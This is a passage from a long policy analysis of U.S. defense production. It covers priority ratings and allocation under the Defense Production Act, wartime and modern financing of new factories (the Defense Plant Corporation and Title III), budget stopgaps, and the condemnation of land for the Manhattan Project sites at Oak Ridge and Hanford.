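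The plan was meant to stop one program from taking the metal another needed. It could have done that without raising total output, so totals are a weaker test of whether the country was making the right things. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find few signs that waste fell. Munitions output per ton of steel was already rising before the plan and rose faster only briefly afterward. In merchant shipbuilding, labor productivity rose about 12 percent between the time the plan took full effect and the production peak, and they attribute most of that to long production runs. The office that distributed aluminum for aircraft at first overstated its needs and kept what amounted to a double set of books.

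The decision to order less probably helped more, because no system of ratings or allotments could have fitted the services' original programs into the available capacity. In January 1942 those programs came to about $60 billion for the year, while the War Production Board's staff thought about $40 billion was feasible. In October the board's planners found that the programs for 1943, at $115 billion, were also impossible. The services resisted, but on November 12 the Army cut its 1942 supply program to $31 billion, half of what it had planned in February.

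Controlling metal also did little to relieve component shortages. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves, motors or turbines, which remained under the old priority ratings. A manufacturer with more AA-1 orders than it could fill at once filled them in the order it received them. The Navy could therefore get electrical equipment for a ship a year from launch while an urgent Army program waited.

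In February 1943 the board began to approve and freeze delivery schedules for the scarcest components. That June it added a voluntary system for tracing each part to the weapon that needed it. The board made the system compulsory in September and dropped it the following February because the paperwork took too long.

Eberstadt designed the plan in six weeks, but it took another eight months to come into full operation, and Nelson had fired him by the time it started. Eberstadt's papers suggest that the hardest part was finding people who understood materials control and would move to Washington.

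### The rules for rated orders today

The Commerce Department runs the main modern version of the ratings system, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, for industrial goods under Title I of the DPA. The Agriculture, Energy, Health and Transportation departments run similar systems for food, energy, health resources and civil transport.

The government can rate an order once it judges that the order serves the national defense, but controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market requires two further findings. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The statute requires these findings only for control of the civilian market, although the Congressional Research Service describes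 them as conditions for any use of Title I.

The proposed DPA Modernization Act would make ratings harder to use in peacetime. The president could invoke the priorities power only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Pentagon now rates much of its ordinary procurement without any such emergency or disaster. A president could probably meet the new requirement by declaring an emergency.

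There are only two ratings, DO and DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. A code after the rating identifies the program but does not affect priority. For example, DX-A2 is a top-rated order for missiles or space. When two DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier required delivery date goes first, which avoids the problem with the Navy's electrical equipment in 1943.

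According to a Department of Commerce (2025) guide for companies, a rated order must contain the rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature or name, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use. If any of these is missing, the order is legally unrated. A supplier that gives it priority anyway loses its protection against claims from the customers it delays.

A supplier has 10 working days to accept or reject a DX order in writing and 15 for a DO order. A buyer can set a shorter deadline in an order for emergency preparedness, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019).

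The supplier normally has to accept, even if this means delaying customers it has already promised to serve. There are some exceptions:

- It must reject a delivery date that it cannot meet, and offer the earliest date it can. A conflict with unrated or lower-rated orders is not a valid reason to miss the date.
- It may reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment.
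- It may reject an order for something it does not supply, which limits the government's power to make a firm take on a new product.

Once a supplier accepts a rated order, it must put the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) exempted orders under $125,000 from this duty. The system has no legal force outside the United States, so a foreign supplier can ignore a rating. The Pentagon has partly filled this gap through security-of-supply arrangements with allied governments, including Japan, South Korea, Israel and Norway.

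A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum penalties were the same under the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943, but inflation has since made the fine trivial for a large company.

### One order, three suppliers

Suppose the Army places a DO-rated order for interceptor missiles. The missile maker buys rocket motors from a second company, which buys steel motor cases from a forge. Each company takes as long to respond as the rules allow, and the first two each take five more working days to write their own orders.

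| Step | Working day, DO order | Working day, DX order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile maker receives the Army's order | 0 | 0 |
| Missile maker accepts | 15 | 10 |
| Motor maker receives a rated order | 20 | 15 |
| Motor maker accepts | 35 | 25 |
| Forge receives a rated order | 40 | 30 |
| Forge must answer | 55 | 40 |

The forge's binding answer takes eleven weeks under the DO order and eight under the DX order. Both times are close to the worst case. If each company answered in two days and placed its own order a day later, the forge would answer on day 8. Large contractors also usually talk to their suppliers before an order arrives.

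The forge is already making truck axles for a commercial customer and shafts for a submarine. The axles are unrated, so they have to wait. The submarine order is also rated DO and is due sooner, so it stays ahead of the motor cases. The forge expects to finish the cases two months late, so it must reject the requested date and offer the later one. If the motor maker accepts and the change delays its own deliveries, it must tell the missile maker immediately. The missile maker must then tell the Army if the missiles will also be late.

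The Army could ask the Commerce Department for help or seek a DX rating. A DX rating would require the forge to put the motor cases ahead of the submarine shafts if the two conflicted. The Navy would then have a reason to seek a DX rating of its own. The Pentagon has so far kept DX for a small number of programs, but that would be harder to do in a rush to expand many weapons programs at once.

### Vaccine supplies in 2020 and 2021

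During the pandemic in 2020, the Trump administration gave priority ratings to contracts with several vaccine developers before regulators had authorized any of their vaccines. The ratings gave the developers priority for filters, bioreactor bags and time at the contract manufacturers that put drugs into vials. In February 2021 the Biden administration announced that it would use ratings to get Pfizer more filling pumps and filtration equipment.

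Giving vaccine orders priority disrupted the supply of a drug that other patients needed. Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, then the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, which can damage sight. Horizon relied on the contract manufacturer Catalent, which had to put rated vaccine orders first. In December 2020 Horizon announced that Tepezza would run short, and supply did not resume until April 2021. The Defense Production Act protected Catalent from liability for the delay, but it has no general scheme for compensating customers like Horizon.

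The effects also reached the Serum Institute of India, one of the world's largest vaccine makers, which bought some of its supplies from American companies. In April 2021 its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. U.S. officials correctly answered that there was no export ban, but a supplier that has committed all its output to rated orders has nothing left to export. Later that month the administration agreed to send materials to India. In June it removed the ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, which Americans were not yet receiving outside trials.

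The ratings may well have been worth it, given how many people were dying of COVID-19. But the officials who issued them had little reason to know what else Catalent was making, and the process didn't require them to find out.

### When there is not enough capacity

Even the highest rating cannot raise a plant's output beyond what its machines and workers can produce. The Manhattan District ran into this limit at an Allis-Chalmers plant in Wisconsin that was making blowers and electrical equipment for uranium enrichment. Production had fallen badly behind, so in April 1944 the company received AAA ratings for almost $10 million of equipment. The War Production Board also froze the plant's schedule so that other orders could not interrupt it. In July the plant was still on course to miss its deadlines. Officials met in Milwaukee and concluded that it needed about 300 more machinists, and in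 August the board directed the company to move them from its main factory.

Substituting another material can sometimes ease a shortage. The Manhattan Project needed a great deal of copper for its electromagnets, but taking it would have hurt artillery shell production, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

If neither more workers nor a substitute can close the gap, the government has to decide who goes without, which it does through allocation. The regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, provides for three kinds of allocation order. A *set-aside* requires a firm to reserve materials or capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A *directive* requires a firm to take or stop a particular action, such as reducing production of an item. It is the closest modern equivalent to the order that stopped car making. An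 *allotment* sets the maximum amount of something that may go to a specified use, as the Controlled Materials Plan did for metals.

The government has rarely used allocation since the Korean War, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep some masks and medical gloves in the country.

For missiles, an obvious material to ration would be the ammonium perchlorate in their fuel. The Pentagon could give each program a fixed quarterly share to plan within. This would be far simpler than dividing the nation's steel, because ammonium perchlorate has few producers and few large buyers. The government would still need reliable figures on how much each program uses and when, and the War Production Board found that agencies exaggerate their needs when those figures determine their share.

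## Paying for new factories

Rationing ammonium perchlorate among missile programs would not increase the supply, which requires more plant capacity. A company that already sells everything it makes may still refuse to expand. Suppose a new plant takes three years to build and needs ten years of full production to earn back its cost. If the emergency ends after five years, the plant will have run at full production for only two and will then have too few customers. The company could charge very high prices in those two years, but it would have to trust the government to keep paying them.

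After the First World War, the armed forces abruptly canceled contracts, and American manufacturers that had expanded to fill them lost heavily. *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* (Bossie and Mason 2020), a study for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, argues that the memory of those losses did much to discourage expansion in 1940. Jesse Jones, who headed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), the government's main lending agency during the Depression, still expected private investors to pay for most of the permanent new capacity.

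### What the government offered firms from 1940 to 1945

The government's mildest incentive was a tax break. A firm that built an approved defense plant could deduct 20 percent of the cost from its taxable income each year, instead of the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. For a $10 million building, it could deduct $2 million a year for five years rather than $500,000 a year for twenty. The firm still had to finance the building, and was left with it even if it had no use for it. The program covered $6.5 billion of facilities, about a fifth of private fixed investment during the war. Bossie and Mason think it changed little, because firms mostly used it for safe projects with a clear postwar use, which they would probably have built anyway.

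The government also tried reimbursing contractors who built plants with private loans. It promised to repay the full cost in 60 monthly installments and take possession of the plant, which the contractor could buy back at cost minus depreciation. Few firms took the offer. Payments started only when the plant was finished, so the contractor and its bank carried the risk that construction would go wrong or the war would end early.

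The RFC's own loans also financed few projects at first, because a 1934 law allowed it to lend only when private credit was unavailable and the loan was sound enough to make repayment reasonably certain. In June 1940 Congress gave the RFC broader powers for defense, and on August 22 the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, that could own factories itself.

Wright Aeronautical's case shows why it mattered who owned a new plant. The company had an order for 12,000 aircraft engines and not enough capacity to make them. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation first proposed a loan that Wright would repay out of the price of each engine. This would have left Wright in debt if the orders stopped, or owning a plant bought with government money if they continued. They instead agreed that the Defense Plant Corporation would pay for the plant and own it, and Wright would rent it for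 a dollar a year, so Wright would not be left with the debt if the orders stopped.

This became the main wartime method. By the end of 1945 the Defense Plant Corporation had authorized $8.97 billion for plants and equipment, according to RFC chairman Henderson's *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946). (Bossie and Mason give $9.7 billion authorized and $7.8 billion paid out.) White's *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* records that the government, across all agencies, directly financed two thirds of the roughly $25 billion the country spent on industrial facilities during the war. The policy journal *American Affairs* estimates that the Defense Plant Corporation's plants accounted for 96 percent of American synthetic rubber production, 90 percent of magnesium and 71 percent of aircraft and aircraft engines.

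Henderson's quarterly figures, added up here by year, show when the RFC and its subsidiaries committed the money.

| Year | Authorized for war plants and equipment |
| --- | --- |
| 1940, from late June | $0.32 billion |
| 1941 | $1.78 billion |
| 1942 | $5.15 billion |
| 1943 | $1.51 billion |
| 1944 | $0.60 billion |
| 1945 | $0.43 billion |

The RFC authorized $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 1942, more than in the previous year and a half. It could move quickly after Pearl Harbor partly because the Defense Plant Corporation had been writing leases for more than a year. The RFC also didn't always have to wait for Congress to vote the full cost of a plant. In about 70 percent of cases, the agency that wanted the plant, most often the War Department, agreed to repay part of the cost immediately and the rest later if Congress appropriated the money. At the end of 1945, the agencies still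 owed about $2 billion.

Nearly two thirds of the $9.8 billion in the table went to machinery and equipment rather than buildings. That made machine tools, such as lathes and grinders, a likely bottleneck. Small specialized firms made most of these tools and could not afford to build them without orders. The Defense Plant Corporation therefore ordered tools before there were buyers and paid 30 percent in advance. If a war contractor bought the tool, the maker returned the advance. Otherwise the corporation paid the remaining 70 percent and stored the tool.

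The corporation placed just under $2 billion of these orders and had to store only $23 million worth of tools, most of which it later sold. Henderson puts the RFC's net investment in unsold tools at under $3 million. Bossie and Mason cite an estimate that the program took six months off the production of a four-engine bomber. The program cost so little because the tools were needed, and most makers only lacked proof of that in time.

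From 1942 the armed services also guaranteed bank loans, known as V loans, to their contractors. If a contractor defaulted, the service that had hired it covered most of the bank's loss. Banks made 8,771 of these loans, worth $10.3 billion, and lost about 0.06 percent of the money. Because the contractor still owed the debt, the guarantees probably suited firms that needed cash for wages and materials to fill their orders better than firms deciding whether to build a plant.

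Bossie and Mason find that the government owned more of the new plant in industries where production had changed more. Existing steel companies made most of the investment in steel. Henderson gives the RFC much more credit for steel, but he was describing his own agency. The government usually owned the new aircraft plants, and it made essentially all the investment in synthetic rubber, which had barely existed as an American industry. After Japan captured 97 percent of the country's natural rubber supply, the rubber program built 51 plants for about $700 million. The government kept most of them until after the Korean War and then sold them at a small profit.

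### From a shortfall to a factory under Title III

Title III of the DPA has been the main standing authority for this kind of help since 1950. Its early results were large. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that American aluminum production rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million by 1954, and that nitrogen capacity grew from 1.6 million tons to 2.9 million between 1950 and 1955.

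Most awards now go through Section 303, which covers purchases, purchase commitments, subsidies and equipment. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, set out its requirements, which come in roughly this order:

1. **Shortfall.** An agency finds that American industry cannot supply enough of something that the national defense needs.
2. **Presidential determination.** The president must personally find that the shortfall threatens national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to fix it in time, and that Title III is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to do so.
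3. **Notice to Congress.** The House and Senate committees that oversee the act receive written notice of the shortfall.
4. **The $50 million threshold.** If fixing the shortfall will cost more than $50 million in total, the committees get 30 days to comment and Congress must authorize the spending by law.
5. **Award.** The agency chooses a company and negotiates an agreement.
6. **Construction and output.** The company builds, installs equipment and starts production, while the agency checks its progress against agreed targets.

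The president can waive the determination and the steps in Congress during a national emergency, or after finding that the shortfall would severely impair national defense. Presidents have used this waiver "with some regularity," according to the Congressional Research Service. President Biden used it in February 2023, and President Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026. The waiver was meant for emergencies, but it is also the easiest way around the $50 million threshold, which is low for a modern factory.

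Without a waiver, the second step, a presidential determination, takes 6 to 12 months, according to defense officials cited in *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. No company can sign an agreement during this legal lag. Awards then take more time. For years a single Air Force contracting office in Dayton, Ohio, handled the Pentagon's Title III agreements. The Hudson Institute found that at one point in fiscal 2025 the government had committed only about 18 percent of $2 billion in available funds.

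### Loans, guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies

Each kind of Title III support addresses a different reason a company might not build a factory. Suppose a company is considering a $40 million plant that would make 1,000 tons a year of a chemical for rocket fuel, at a running cost of $10,000 a ton. It must decide whether the plant will pay for itself in five years.

A *loan* gives the company the $40 million, which it must repay with interest. This helps if banks won't lend, but it doesn't provide customers. If the price of the chemical collapses, the company still owes the money.

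With a *loan guarantee*, a bank lends the money and the government promises to cover some or all of the loss if the company can't repay. The government pays little unless the company defaults, and the bank can charge less interest. As with V loans, the company keeps the commercial risk. Congress must specifically appropriate the budget authority for both loans and guarantees. Outside a declared emergency, the president must also find "reasonable assurance" that the borrower can repay, a condition much like the one that restricted the RFC before June 1940.

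A *purchase commitment* addresses the fear of losing customers. Suppose the government promises to buy up to 1,000 tons a year for five years at $20,000 a ton if the company cannot get a better price elsewhere. The table shows the five-year results, ignoring interest and taxes and assuming the government resells what it buys at the market price.

| Market price per ton | Company without the commitment | Company with the commitment | Cost to the government |
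| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25,000 | $35 million profit | $35 million profit | Nothing |
| $15,000 | $15 million loss | $10 million profit | $25 million |
| $12,000 | $30 million loss | $10 million profit | $40 million |

The commitment costs the government nothing if demand stays high, which is why the machine tool program cost so little. But the government has to be able to pay up to $100 million over the five years, and it can't easily promise money for later years when Congress appropriates funds one year at a time.

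A *subsidy* lowers the company's costs whatever happens to the price. A $20 million grant toward the same plant would turn the $15 million loss at $15,000 a ton into a $5 million profit. At $12,000 a ton, the company would still lose $10 million. At $25,000 a ton, the government would have paid $20 million to a company that would have made $35 million without it.

Agencies have nonetheless relied mostly on grants. The Hudson Institute counted 28 grants in a snapshot of fiscal 2025 and no loans, guarantees, purchases or purchase commitments. It cites Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program of 2020, as a case where purchase commitments persuaded companies to build capacity early. One defense official said of purchase commitments that "no one is letting us use it." The GAO found one Title III loan from fiscal 2018 to 2024, a $410 million loan in 2023 to a company that makes vaccines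 and critical medicines. The Pentagon's DPA office told the GAO that it lacked the expertise to use loans more.

Section 303 also lets the government buy equipment and install it in a private factory. This power is the closest surviving equivalent of the Defense Plant Corporation. A newer approach is to buy part of the company. In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The company cited Section 303 as the legal basis. The section lets the president "make provision" for various incentives but doesn't mention shares.

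### The money since 2020

Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal 2020, mostly in occasional large sums. Besides the $10 billion in the pandemic law, the Congressional Research Service lists $1 billion in an earlier pandemic law, $600 million in a 2022 Ukraine aid law, $500 million in the Inflation Reduction Act and $1 billion in the 2025 budget law.

The Pentagon then asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, more than twice as much as Congress had provided in all those years. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Spending that much well would be hard, since agencies made only 222 Title III investments, worth about $3.2 billion in total, from fiscal 2018 to 2024. By law, any uncommitted money above $750 million in the DPA Fund at the end of a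 fiscal year also goes back to the Treasury, not counting money Congress appropriated that year. Unless Congress changes that limit, the Pentagon would have roughly two years to commit nearly all of the $30.4 billion.

The awards that drew the most attention in 2026 were for energy. They were funded from the 2025 budget law's $1 billion, which Republican lawmakers had intended largely for fossil fuel projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists the awards.

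| Project | Support announced by late October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Expansion of an oil refinery in Tyler, Texas | No amount given |

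### How long projects take and what they achieve

Complete timelines are hard to find because public announcements usually end with the award. The closest to complete is the one for the Virginia and West Virginia power lines. Trump made his determination on grid equipment in April 2026, and the Energy Department announced the award in mid-October, so that step took about six months even with a waiver. The department expects the work to take another two years.

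The health department's first awards took slightly longer to arrange. The department became responsible for its own Title III investments in December 2023 and made its first ones, for drug ingredients, in August and September 2024. Its officials told the GAO that the process was difficult the first time and should go faster after that.

A company used Title III money to expand production of swabs for COVID-19 tests, then closed one of its factories in late 2023 because demand had fallen sharply. The closure doesn't make the award a mistake, since the country needed the swabs when it paid for them. But it does suggest that manufacturers in 1940 had good reason to worry that demand would fall after the emergency.

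The GAO's 2025 audit is the best overall account of results, though it covers spending more fully than output. By November 2024, companies had completed 85 of the 222 investments, and 130 were still under way. Defense officials gave the auditors outcomes for 74 of the completed investments. One engine-part maker said that securing a source would have taken more than twice as long without the money. The Pentagon monitors some projects for up to five years after they end but has no consistent information beyond that. The GAO also testified in 2025 that the agency managing the pandemic loan program had still not evaluated whether the program worked.

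The largest share of the spending, about $730 million, went to companies that the pandemic had hurt financially, so it mostly preserved capacity rather than adding any. Missiles and munitions received $247 million, slightly less than the $250 million for electric heat pumps.

### When a budget law blocks higher production

A company with a new factory still needs orders, and the Pentagon often cannot increase them at the start of a fiscal year. If Congress hasn't passed a full-year budget by October 1, it usually passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at about the previous year's level. It normally also prohibits new programs and higher production rates, so that agencies don't make commitments that Congress may later reject.

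The stopgap funding law in force until December 11, 2026, follows this pattern. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, a summary of the law, says the Pentagon may not use the money to start new programs, enter multiyear contracts or raise production rates unless the law specifically allows it. According to GovCon Wire, an item can enter production only if Congress funded its production in fiscal 2026 or earlier.

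Suppose the Pentagon bought 400 interceptors in fiscal 2026 and both parties in Congress agree that it should buy 800 in fiscal 2027. Until the full-year budget passes, the Pentagon can buy only at the 2026 rate. A priority rating would move its order ahead of other customers' orders but could not make the order larger. A new missile would have to wait for the budget even if the design were finished and the factory ready.

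Congress relies on stopgap funding almost every year. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) found that stopgaps covered an average of about 123 days a year from fiscal 2011 to 2025. Of the 74 weapons and equipment programs it surveyed, 36 reported schedule effects, such as late contracts or deliveries. GAO did not choose the programs at random, so the proportion may be different across the Pentagon. Before fiscal 2018, the Pentagon had identified about 75 weapons programs that the ban on new starts would delay and nearly 40 that the limit on quantities would affect, according to the Congressional Research Service. Munitions purchases were among those affected that year. The Pentagon's comptroller, David Norquist, summed up the effect as "stop, wait, don't award that contract yet," in Defense Daily's *Continuing Resolutions Slowing Munitions Buys, DoD Official Says* (2017).

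The Pentagon can ask Congress for exceptions, known as anomalies, to the limits, as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) explains. The 2026 stopgap includes one for finishing Navy ships already under construction. The limits apply only to money that the stopgap provides. The October 2026 energy awards could go ahead because their money came from the 2025 budget law. For a munitions buildout, Congress should appropriate money for higher production before the fiscal year begins or write an exception into the stopgap.

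### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would rewrite much of Title III. The Congressional Research Service's account of the bill includes these changes:

| Rule | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the Section 303 determination | The president | A member of the interagency DPA Committee |
| Spending threshold | $50 million | $100 million |
| Section 303 spending above the threshold | Needs an act of Congress | Needs only notice to Congress |
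| Emergency waiver | Available | Abolished |
| Year-end limit on uncommitted funds | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Manager of the DPA Fund | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of the Treasury |
| Subsidies | No time limit | One year, with renewals of up to 180 days |
| Government shareholdings | Not mentioned | Must stay below 15 percent of the company |

The bill would probably speed up ordinary projects, since an official's determination should take less time than the president's and a large award would no longer need its own law. It would also take away the waiver that presidents now use to move faster. Whether the new process would be as fast as the waiver depends on how quickly the committee member can make the determination. The member would have to consult the committee's executive director, who under the bill would be the White House budget director.

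The limit on subsidies makes them poorly suited to the problem of idle factories, because a company that needs three years to build can't rely on a payment that lasts one year and may not be renewed. Purchase commitments would therefore be the better tool for a new plant. The bill would encourage them for critical minerals through a program that could offer price floors and purchase agreements in the United States, other NATO countries and other major allies.

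Several provisions are meant to prevent favoritism. A company could not receive Title III money if the president, the vice president, a committee member or one of their close relatives held at least 20 percent of it. The government could buy shares only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, and would have to sell them as soon as commercially feasible.

### Favored industries or missing capital?

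Good recent evidence supports Grabow's charge that presidents of both parties use the DPA to subsidize favored industries. The Biden administration paid for heat pumps and the Trump administration for coal plants, each in the name of national defense. Roll Call notes that officials announced several of the October 2026 awards alongside Republican candidates in competitive races, weeks before the midterm elections. Officials also promoted the awards as a way to lower energy bills. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts doubted the refinery money would lower fuel prices much.

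Defenders of Title III argue that it fills gaps left by private capital. Jeb Nadaner, a former Trump administration official, told the Hudson Institute that such gaps can stop the production of crucial military systems. The argument is strongest when the military is almost the only customer. A bank deciding whether to finance a second ammonium perchlorate plant has to predict how many missiles the Pentagon will order in ten years. The Pentagon is much better placed to know that, or at least to promise it. Bossie and Mason similarly argue that the government's main advantage in the 1940s was that it could bear risks that would have ruined a private firm.

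Whether an award fills a gap depends on why nobody has built the plant already. The Constitution pipeline has potential customers, and its best-known obstacle has been opposition from New York officials, which $42 million does not remove. Rocket fuel ingredients are a much better fit for an award. The Hudson Institute, which supports the act, still found little evidence that Title III spending had strengthened whole industries rather than individual companies, and it noted that few studies had tried to measure this.

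Some scholars favor a return to public ownership. *Public Factories* (2026) argues that federal, state and local governments have regularly owned factories throughout American history and could do so again where important goods are scarce or their supply is at risk. For weapons, the main advantage of public ownership is that a government can keep a plant idle between emergencies without going bankrupt. But it would still have to pay for maintenance and a core staff during the idle years, when Congress is most likely to cut the funding.

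## Taking land for new sites

When a government builds or pays for a factory, the people living on the best site may not want to sell. The government can then use condemnation, which means taking private land for public use and compensating the owner. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation," which courts usually interpret as fair market value. Owners and officials often disagree about that value, sometimes for years, so a rapid buildout depends on whether the government can start construction before the dispute is settled.

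### Taking the land before settling the price

In ordinary condemnation, an agency files a petition in court, a judge confirms that the agency has the authority to take the land, and a jury or a panel of valuers sets the price. The government gets title only when the case ends. *United States v. Certain Lands, Etc* (1941), from the Eastern District of New York, contrasts this procedure, which New York law still followed, with the one Congress had created for federal agencies ten years earlier.

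Congress passed the Declaration of Taking Act on February 26, 1931, to speed up public works during the Depression. It changed the order of the steps:

1. The agency files its petition. With the petition, or at any time before judgment, it also files a declaration of taking, which describes the land, states the public use and estimates the compensation.
2. The government deposits the estimated amount with the court, and title passes to it immediately.
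3. The judge decides when and on what terms the occupants must leave, a power set out in the US Code (1994).
4. The owner can ask to withdraw money from the deposit and still dispute the price.
5. If the final award is higher than the deposit, the government pays the difference with interest.

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for example, the government deposited $8,572 for one farm. Owners there could usually withdraw 75 percent at first, which in this case would have been about $6,400. A local panel later valued the farm at $12,250, and a federal jury then awarded $16,000. The government owed another $7,428, plus interest at 6 percent a year, but it had owned the land throughout the dispute.

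To file a declaration of taking, the government still has to survey each tract, find out who owns it, appraise it and provide the money. Title II of the Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the government take possession before doing most of that. An agency could occupy and build on land as soon as it filed a petition, and could file the declaration later. It could also start using land it had bought without first getting the Attorney General's approval of the title, which the law normally required.

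The courts cooperated. In *United States v. 23.263 Acres of Land* (Bowen, 1942), a judge described a petition in which the Maritime Commission's chairman had simply certified the date he needed possession, leaving the court to determine compensation. Justice Frankfurter later described a 1943 case in Springfield, Massachusetts, in which the Army filed its petition and, the same day, received permission to move in.

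Possession without a declaration was faster for the government but worse for owners, who could lose the use of their land before there was any money in court for them to withdraw. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Dow* (1958) that when the government moved in first, the taking dated from its entry rather than from the later declaration. The date matters because land and crop prices can rise quickly in wartime.

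### Three sites for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project needed land for three main sites within about five months. Oak Ridge was for enriching uranium and testing a pilot reactor, Hanford in Washington State was for making plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico was for designing the bomb.

| | Oak Ridge | Hanford | Los Alamos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site chosen | September 1942 | January 1943 | November 1942 |
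| Main legal method | Possession order, then declarations of taking | Possession order, then purchases, leases and declarations | Transfer of federal land and purchase of private land |
| Area | About 58,800 acres | About 428,000 acres | About 54,000 acres |
| People displaced | Roughly 3,000 | Up to about 1,500 | A boarding school and some two to three dozen homesteading families |
| Notice to leave | Under six weeks for the first owners | 30 days at first, then extensions; two days for those still there in July | About two months for the school |
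| Construction began | Late 1942 | Spring 1943 | Winter of 1942–43 |
| First operation | Pilot reactor, November 1943 | First production reactor, September 1944 | Laboratory, spring 1943 |

#### Oak Ridge

The Army ordered the acquisition of 56,200 acres on September 29, 1942. It filed a petition on October 6, and the court gave it possession from October 7, eight days after the order. Owners could stay if they were not in the way. The Army asked those in the first construction areas to leave by November 15, and most others by dates between December and mid-February.

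The Army normally preferred to buy land by agreement. According to the Manhattan District's land history, the Army condemned almost everything at Oak Ridge because so many titles were defective. Lawyers would have had to clear each title before a direct purchase, but condemnation let the government take the land first and leave the lawyers to work out later who should receive the money.

The money came too late for many owners. The Army filed its first declarations of taking on November 18, three days after the first deadline to leave. By the end of the year, its declarations covered only 185 of the eventual 806 tracts. The Army had no funds for moving costs. Trucks were scarce, the government was rationing tires and gasoline, and construction workers were already filling nearby houses. Some families had moved to the area only recently, after the Tennessee Valley Authority took their previous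 farms for its dams. The Army let some owners without money stay longer and never asked the court to evict anyone.

The notices also gave a false purpose. James Jett, who had 106 acres, received one that described the project as the Kingston Demolition Range, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Secrecy led to rumors that the government was taking farms for a private company.

Owners complained most about the appraisals. The Manhattan District's figures show how the final payments compared with them.

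| How the price was settled | Tracts | Original appraisals | Final payments | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner accepted the appraisal or less | 506 | $0.94 million | $0.93 million | About the same |
| Negotiated above the appraisal | 151 | $0.48 million | $0.64 million | +33 percent |
| Jury verdict | 149 | $0.72 million | $1.01 million | +41 percent |
| Total | 806 | $2.14 million | $2.59 million | +21 percent |

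Some owners said that the appraisals were only half the land's true value. The Army replied that the final average of about $47 an acre was far less than twice the original appraisals. That average is limited evidence against the owners' claim, because most of the owners it covers had accepted the Army's figure without a trial, and some probably needed the money too soon to wait for one. The jury cases may overstate how low the appraisals were, since owners with the strongest complaints were more likely to go to court. An Agriculture Department specialist who reviewed the appraisals in 1943 found them generous enough.

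Both sides were partly right because they meant different things by value. The appraisers used past sales between willing buyers and sellers, but hundreds of families needed farms at the same time, and asking prices rose for miles around. An owner could receive fair market value for a farm and still be unable to buy a similar one.

A House subcommittee heard complaints at Clinton and Kingston on August 11 and 12, 1943. Owners described appraisers who had never met them, belongings they had sold at a loss, and negotiators who misled them about payment. The Army acknowledged one case of misrepresentation and had already dismissed the negotiator. In December, when the pilot reactor had been running for a month, the subcommittee's chairman released ten recommendations, including a review of payments and more consideration of relocation costs. The Army rejected the review as impractical and said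 that paying for relocation would take an act of Congress.

#### Hanford

At Hanford, the Army controlled a much larger area without buying most of it. It planned to take full ownership of about 127,000 acres, including the construction area and the town of Richland, and to lease another 189,000 surrounding acres. On a further 41,000 acres, owners kept their land but agreed not to let the population increase. The Army paid $223 in total for these agreements, usually a dollar a tract. The federal government already owned the remaining 71,000 acres.

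The Secretary of War issued the directive on February 8, 1943, and a judge granted possession 15 days later. According to Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford*, residents received letters on March 6 giving them 30 days to leave. But the Army did not expect large-scale construction before summer. It let many farmers stay to tend their crops and delayed the declarations of taking, hoping to buy more land by agreement. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Acquisition* explains that officials also wanted to avoid criticism for wasting food during the war.

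The delay made the land more expensive. The first appraisals valued farms as of February 23, when nothing was growing. The Justice Department then decided to value them as of the date the Army took possession or filed a declaration, whichever came first. By then the trees were full of fruit, and land and crop prices had risen.

Growers and former owners were working beside land the Army had already taken over, people were stealing crops, and officials worried about security. On July 5 the Army ended the arrangement, ordering everyone still in the area it was buying to leave within two days. It then used federal prisoners to harvest what remained, which angered farmers who had expected to sell a very good crop. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called the decision to let farmers stay "very disastrous financially," according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Evicted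 from the Land*. He also blamed sympathetic juries.

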